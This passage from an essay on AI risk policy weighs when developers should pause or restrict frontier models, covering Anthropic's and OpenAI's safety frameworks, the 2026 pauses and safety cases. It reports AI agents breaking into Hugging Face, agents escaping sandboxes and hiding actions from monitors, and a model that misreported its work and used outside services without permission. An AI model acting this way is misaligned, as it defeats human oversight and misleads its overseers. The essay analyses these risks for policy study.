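But a government that lets development continue also relies on a judgment that the risk is low enough. Unreliable estimates are a reason to look for policies that work well across a wide range of estimates, not to treat the risk as zero. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Requiring companies to report accidents might qualify, but a long halt to development would not, because it would be a mistake if the risk were very low.

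*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, an essay carried by Homeland Security News Wire, objects that the possibility of extinction distorts the calculation. Once extinction is on one side, almost any loss on the other seems tolerable, even though the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. It recommends following the example of the physicists who calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

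The warning about severity is correct, but requiring extraordinary evidence before taking precautions is harder to accept. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 999, the break-even probability of disaster is one in a thousand. Evidence that leaves a 1% chance of disaster then justifies holding back, even though it is far from showing that the disaster will happen.

The comparison with the bomb is also limited, because the physicists could compare energy gains with energy losses, while nobody has an equally clear test for whether people will keep control of a very capable AI system. Gowers mentions that mathematicians might contribute a better theoretical foundation, but Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably help far more, at least in the short term.

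### Lives lost through delay

A slowdown could itself lead to deaths if AI would have improved medicine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

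Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live without advanced AI, and successful AI would give her 1,000. If she cares only about her expected years left, she should prefer building AI to never having it as long as the risk that it kills her immediately is below 96%.

However, delaying AI does much less harm than never building it. In Jones's example, AI lowers yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%. Among eight billion people, that prevents 40 million deaths a year, or 0.5% of the deaths extinction would cause. If we count only deaths, a one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.5 percentage points. A reduction of 0.1 points, the figure in Gowers's calculation, would save eight million lives in expectation, fewer than the 40 million lost to the delay. A reduction of 2 points would save 160 million.

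Adding a one-year delay to Jones's second model gives nearly the same answer. With a risk aversion of 2, growth of 10% and mortality cut in half, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers a 10% risk of extinction to about 9.5%. Giving more weight to the future hardly changes this. Even in the case where society should accept a 91% risk rather than go without AI forever, it should wait a year if that lowers a 10% risk by about half a percentage point. So a large benefit from eventually having AI is not a strong argument for having it immediately.

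Bostrom's models include progress in safety, and in many of them some delay is best. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), he recommends, in many cases, moving quickly until AI is about as capable as people, then pausing briefly before full deployment. Giving extra weight to the people who are worst off shortens the best timeline further. He also thinks a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

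Bostrom's conclusions in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leave out a major part of the possible loss. In a note to the online version, he says that he originally planned to include an analysis aimed at minimising extinction risk, and that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. If future generations count, a delay that makes their existence more likely is worth much more than its value to people alive today.

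### The value of waiting

If people delay AI by mistake, they can still build it later, but nobody can correct the mistake if they go ahead and everyone dies. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even when going ahead immediately has a positive expected value, because people may learn something that changes the decision. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value".

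Suppose that deploying a system gains 100 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is dangerous, and that the chance that it is dangerous is 8%. Deploying it now has an expected value of 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 1,000 = 12. Waiting a year loses 5, but tests during that year might reveal the danger in time to cancel the deployment. For simplicity, suppose the tests never reject a safe system.

| Chance that the tests detect a dangerous system | Expected value of waiting |
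|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 10% | 15 |
| 50% | 47 |
| 100% | 87 |

Waiting a year is better if the tests would detect more than about 6% of dangerous systems, assuming a loss of 1,000. With a loss of 500, they would have to detect more than 12.5%.

Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that delaying a transformative technology can be best when its harms are hard to reverse. Jones left this possibility out of his own model, but noted that society might do well to wait until it had reduced the risk as far as it could. A post for effective altruists, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds a pause to his model. The code for its original results contained an error. With the corrected code, released in August 2025, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

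How much people can learn from a pause depends on when it happens. Amodei thought that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models about how to build AI well and what can go wrong. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he wanted companies to use the extra time for alignment (getting systems to behave as their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside them), testing and more careful operations.

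Bostrom and Amodei both see more value in slowing down late than early. Bostrom would often pause after developers have built a very capable system, while Amodei wants to slow the building itself. Elon Musk's position was closer to Bostrom's. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

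An incident in July 2026 suggests that waiting until deployment to act may be too late. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Withholding the model from the public did not prevent the harm, because it happened during the test.

Waiting also causes irreversible losses. People who die before a cure arrives cannot benefit from it, and a careful developer that loses its lead may never regain it. The example above assigns a fixed loss of 5 to a year's delay, but the loss could be much larger if a rival used that year to take the lead.

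### Rivals and the restraint of one company

A company that slows down alone may allow another company to build the same system less carefully. Suppose the leading developer creates a 10% risk of catastrophe if it moves fast and a 6% risk if it slows down, while a less careful rival would create a 15% risk. Whether slowing down reduces the overall risk depends on how likely the rival is to take the lead.

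| Chance that the rival takes the lead | Overall risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 1 in 4 | 8.25% |
| 1 in 2 | 10.5% |

If the chance is above 4 in 9, the company's restraint makes a catastrophe more likely. If an agreement or a law slows both companies so that the careful one stays ahead, the risk falls to 6%. Each company acting alone may therefore have a good reason to move fast, although everyone would be safer if both slowed down.

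This argument can also become an excuse, because every developer can regard the others as less careful. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of an earlier essay by Amodei, Mowshowitz criticised Amodei for saying that others would go ahead regardless and for ruling out stronger action. Companies that reason this way help create the race they cite as a reason for moving fast.

Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that safe practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. He admits in the sequel that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In terms of the table above, leading reduces the risk only if it improves other companies' safety enough to outweigh the harm from faster progress.

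### The debate over pace in late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for thinking that AI had become more dangerous. First, since about that summer, AI systems had been doing much more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared that they could improve too quickly for people to control them. Second, he thought the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

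He described three steps that do not have to follow a strict order.

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

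Anthropic committed to the first step alone. This had little effect on its ability to compete and did not by itself slow anything, but Amodei argued that outsiders need such access to check any later agreement on speed. The other two steps address the problem of rivals because they would slow several developers at once.

Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the proposal and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported it, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania wondered why the Chinese government, which readily suppresses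 other things it considers harmful, wasn't already trying to slow AI research. If China did not take part, a slowdown could still reduce the risk if American companies were far enough ahead, but a long one would use up their lead.

Some critics accepted the concern about racing but distrusted the people proposing the remedy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the worst outcomes more likely, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that heavy regulation would protect established companies from new competitors. It also questioned the independence of the evaluators, because Anthropic was paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These conflicts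 of interest are a reason to want evaluators whom the companies neither choose nor pay, and to count reduced competition among the drawbacks of a slowdown, but they do not show that AI is safe.

Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, starts from the opposite position to Amodei but reaches the same conclusion, arguing that going slowly would make progress smoother and so faster in the end. If he is right, the cost of delay d is negative, and slowing down would be the better choice even for people who think the risk of extinction is negligible, unless it also helped a more dangerous rival.

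In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because of AI's benefits, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that people can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained on 2 December that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. That belief matters to the choice between a slowdown and a complete stop, because slowing down a little would not be enough if careful development still left a large risk.

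The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require developers of the most advanced models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent reviews, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). These requirements could help people estimate the risk, but they would not limit how fast developers build advanced AI. The bill would also override some state laws, though Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes an explanation of the bill, issued on 19 November by one of its sponsors, under which more protective state laws would survive.

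Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On 1 December it was still unclear what Congress would do about AI. Some incoming committee leaders were reportedly resisting a special panel on AI because they wanted to keep their own authority over it.

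## When AI developers cannot rule out a danger

Until a law sets limits on AI, companies decide for themselves which of their models need extra protection. Anthropic and OpenAI have both sometimes treated a model as dangerous because they could not rule out the danger, although no test had confirmed it.

### What it takes to rule a danger out

Releasing a dangerous model without adequate protection causes a loss of L, and restricting a safe one causes a loss of k. If the restrictions would prevent the loss of L, the break-even formula implies that the developer should impose them whenever the probability of danger is above k/(k + L). If k is 1 and L is 999, this threshold is one in a thousand. A developer who waited for proof of danger would release many models whose probability of danger is far above the threshold.

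A clean test result may not bring the probability of danger low enough. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, and the tests are independent. Each test detects 90% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm.

| Tests passed | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.011% |

After two clean tests the probability is still slightly above one in a thousand, so the developer should keep the restrictions. Real tests are rarely independent. For example, a model may pass all three tests because the testers don't know how to get the best performance out of it.

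Testing cannot bring the probability to zero, so taken literally the rule would cover every model ever built. In practice, "cannot rule out" has to mean that the remaining probability is above some threshold, which depends on k and L. Developers usually describe this threshold in words, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether they apply the same one each time.

### Protection for Claude Opus 4

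Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter protections for more capable models, in tiers it calls AI Safety Levels. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the first use of the third level, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The main worry was that someone might use the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The policy called for stricter protection if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was far enough below one. Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below, but warned that the next might not be. It had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the third level of protection, but applied it anyway. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

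The new protections included classifiers, programs that check requests and answers in real time and block those about making such weapons. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's computers. At one megabit a second, for example, a thief would need about three months to copy a terabyte, which gives the company time to notice.

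Anthropic said the classifiers require a moderate amount of extra computing and might occasionally block legitimate questions. These drawbacks are small compared with those of not releasing the model at all, and Anthropic could later reverse the decision to use the classifiers. A fairly weak suspicion of danger is therefore enough to justify the precaution.

Anthropic did rule out a need for the fourth level. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company had promised in 2023 to define that level before reaching the third, but had not publicly done so. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. Outsiders still cannot easily check whether a model needs protections that nobody has published.

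### OpenAI's "High" ratings

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two ratings for dangerous capabilities. A model rated High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one rated Critical could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before the company deploys a High model. A Critical model needs them during development too, even if the company has no plan to release it. An internal group recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice.

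In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. In the system card, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI gave it a High rating in biology and chemistry as a precaution. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, which was the test for that rating. The company had strengthened its safeguards and testing in June to prepare for such a rating. The rating meant that the model had to launch with these safeguards, including training to refuse dangerous requests and systems that monitored conversations about biology. The safeguards also burden biologists, because a legitimate question about a pathogen can look much like a dangerous one.

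OpenAI applied the same reasoning to computer security. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the company was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, and treated it as High in cybersecurity. Again it said it lacked definitive evidence, this time that the model could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. It added monitoring and reserved some advanced uses for people it had vetted. It could also redirect suspicious-looking requests to a less capable model, which inconvenienced security researchers doing legitimate work.

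Restricting a safe model can therefore do harm beyond lost sales. Defending computer systems takes the same skills as attacking them, so safeguards meant to stop attackers can also slow defenders down and leave flaws open for longer. If attackers could get equally capable models elsewhere, a restriction might even contribute to the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent.

### Astra, from suspicion to evidence

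GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. A model meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its uses as an agent.

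The evidence on 1 September was much stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a protected operating system. OpenAI now stated that Astra was Critical.

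OpenAI had acted on the suspicion more than three weeks earlier. If it had waited for the stronger evidence, a model with these abilities would have been under weaker controls during that time. If the suspicion had been wrong, the delay would have hurt the company just as much without protecting anyone.

The September evidence also included tests of the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get round its restrictions on cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other systems to catch the remaining attempts, about one in twelve. It judged that the safeguards together reduced the risk enough for a release. It restricted the most advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, and warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to security.

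Monitoring also required substantial computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) put the amount at roughly 20% of that used to run the models being monitored. Safety staff who received the most serious alerts were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

### When the precaution is a pause

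A developer can apply the same rule consistently and still be more willing to add a filter than to stop training. Suppose a disaster would be a loss of 10,000, each precaution below would prevent it, and taking that precaution when the model is safe would cause the loss listed.

| Precaution | Cost if the model is safe | Break-even probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on dangerous requests | 1 | 1 in 10,001 |
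| Two-week pause | 20 | 1 in 501 |
| Open-ended halt | 2,000 | 1 in 6 |

A one-in-a-thousand probability of danger justifies the filters but neither of the other two measures. If the loss were ten million, the same probability would justify all three. The precautions a developer should take therefore depend on the upper limit it sets on the worst possible loss.

A company that considers only its own losses has a lower cap, because it can lose no more than everything it has, however many people an accident harms. If that is 500 in this example, the company should accept a two-week pause only when the risk is above 1 in 26, instead of 1 in 501. Mowshowitz made a similar distinction in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He thought some expected damage from training might be acceptable if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but that unbounded damage was a very different matter.

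Companies had nevertheless promised to stop in some circumstances. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic's policy was one of the clearest, because the company pledged to pause training if it could not put adequate protections in place.

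Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Anthropic now committed to delaying development only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone could let less careful rivals set the pace. Its other reason concerned the "cannot rule out" standard itself. Its models had passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with people took so long that newer models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic had responded by adding safeguards, but found that such ambiguous evidence did little to persuade governments or other companies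 to act.

Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *Time* that the change was understandable but a bad sign, because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. Stefánsson's planner has the same problem when she ignores small increases in risk.

The new wording also reverses the burden of proof. Under the old pledge, Anthropic had to stop if it could not show that its protections were adequate. Now it has to stop only if somebody concludes that the risk is significant, so it can continue while the evidence is ambiguous. The argument about rivals may justify this for a company acting alone, but it does not make the ambiguous evidence more reassuring.

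### The pauses of 2026

In the months that followed, the two companies nevertheless delayed training several times.

| What the company stopped | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence about Astra | two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind | the same | until 28 August |
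| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | a research model that gained limited internet access | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic's first stage of training for its newest model | no specific incident, according to Amodei | at least six weeks, from November to January |

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for succeeding. It is a particular worry because a model may find that breaking rules also earns the reward.

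OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes, the new model was worse than Astra in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for later versions.

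These decisions show that a company in a close race can stop for a while, contrary to what the case against unilateral pauses might suggest. But most of them came after something had already gone wrong. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had found faults that would count against a release under any standard. The faults would also have made it a worse product, and Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The decision is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would give up a profitable, well-behaved model because of a danger it merely could not rule out. The August restrictions on Astra are better evidence of that, though they only delayed the model by weeks.

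The September pause seems to have been useful. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. It had not found an easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors, but one could still exist. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, discovered in a pilot review earlier in the year that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since repaired the flaws affecting its safeguards, but the two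 organisations had not verified this.

Anthropic's delay is the most purely precautionary of the pauses. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei announced it on 30 November. He called a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said the delay would continue if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, and its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. There was no sign that investors expected the delay to be ruinous, although its cost cannot be determined from one day's trading.

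A developer also loses less by pausing when its rivals are cautious. After OpenAI shelved its model, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic, which then had the lead, was in a position to hold back its own larger models until OpenAI caught up. So although competition makes it hard for one company to pause alone, it can also make pausing easier, as long as each company can see that the others have slowed down.

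Amodei still opposed a general halt, partly because he thought people could build AI safely, but he added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". By that standard, development continues unless Anthropic concludes that people cannot build AI safely, which is much harder to show than that its present methods might fail.

### Tegmark's Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, the physicist who with Bostrom had pointed out a gap in the safety case for RHIC, called on AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. He named it after Arthur Compton and the limit of three in a million for the first atomic bomb test. He estimated this probability at above 90% for a race to build AI that matches or exceeds people. He hoped that if several companies calculated the figure and agreed, governments would feel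 pressure to adopt common safety rules.

Some of the numbers came from experiments with existing models in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), in which Engels, Baek and colleagues, including Tegmark, studied weaker models overseeing stronger ones. They measured the gap between models in Elo points, which are used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven games. They also studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. With a total gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in their other three games, one of which involved finding a hidden flaw in computer code.

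Estimating a Compton constant from these results requires assumptions about how large the gap will be, whether the games resemble real oversight, how often a failure would be irreversible, and how likely the AI is to be hostile. Suppose that oversight fails 48% of the time, as in the debate game, and that every failure with a hostile AI leads to loss of control. The probability of losing control is then 4.8% if the AI has a 10% chance of being hostile, and 43% if it has a 90% chance. The games do not measure this chance, because the researchers assigned the players their goals.

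A low estimate of the danger could not be as reassuring as the physicists' analysis of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, because nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems acquire goals. A rough calculation could still be enough to justify caution. If the break-even probability is one in a thousand, holding back is the better choice whether the estimate is 1%, 5% or 90%. An estimate of one in a million would justify going ahead only if the calculation were very unlikely to be wrong. The calculation Tegmark demands could therefore justify stopping even if it were too rough to justify continuing.

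### Safety cases before training

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on the most advanced models. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and admitted that such arguments would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors.

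The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some guidelines for safer training. Developers should penalise models that cheat in training, check whether models recognise that they are being tested, and keep records that no agent can alter. The automated graders that assign rewards should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since the model might otherwise learn to hide bad intentions from monitors that read it. A monitoring system should be able to pause a training run before it causes harm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

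Mowshowitz thought following the whole list would be far better than current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He was uneasy about relying on a list of known risks. He also wanted an attempt to break the rules to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up.

The evidence OpenAI has published so far gives an idea of what such documents could establish. In one test of Astra, researchers set very hard tasks and left nearby systems open for the model to attack instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol made the attempt in 56% of tests and Astra in none. If a model behaves well in every one of n independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 3/n. (At a higher rate, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%.)

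| Clean tests | Rate the results can rule out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | above about 3% |
| 1,000 | above about 0.3% |
| 3 million | above about 1 in a million |

Showing that a model meets Compton's limit would take about a million clean tests, and the tests would have to resemble real use. It is doubtful that they would if the model can recognise a test, or if its developers prepared it with a particular incident in mind. A clean record is also weak evidence about the next model. Within a month of reporting Astra's results, OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse at staying within its permissions.

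A safety case can reach a lower figure by combining several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains that the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, and more on the model's own alignment after release. If three layers each fail independently one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million. But if there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that a single weakness defeats them all, the total chance of failure is about one in a thousand. A model skilled at finding unknown flaws is the kind of common cause that could defeat both the isolation and the monitoring.

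For now, a safety case might plausibly show that the risk of an ordinary accident in a training run is below 1% or 0.1%, but it cannot show that the risk of losing control of a much more capable system is below one in a million, because most of that risk comes from the chance that the safety case's own argument is wrong. A safety case can still reveal that a particular run is too dangerous, and it gives critics a specific argument to challenge.

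OpenAI has started to give some of its critics access. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether monitors would detect it. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but complained that they got far less than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

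On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed extending the demand to all developers. Amodei wanted the law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This would hold every developer to something like the pledge Anthropic had dropped. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested common standards that would require a company to show its safeguards were adequate each time its models were about to pass a set threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman left open how to enforce these standards and what role governments would play.

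OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' figures, but it calculated them with internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.
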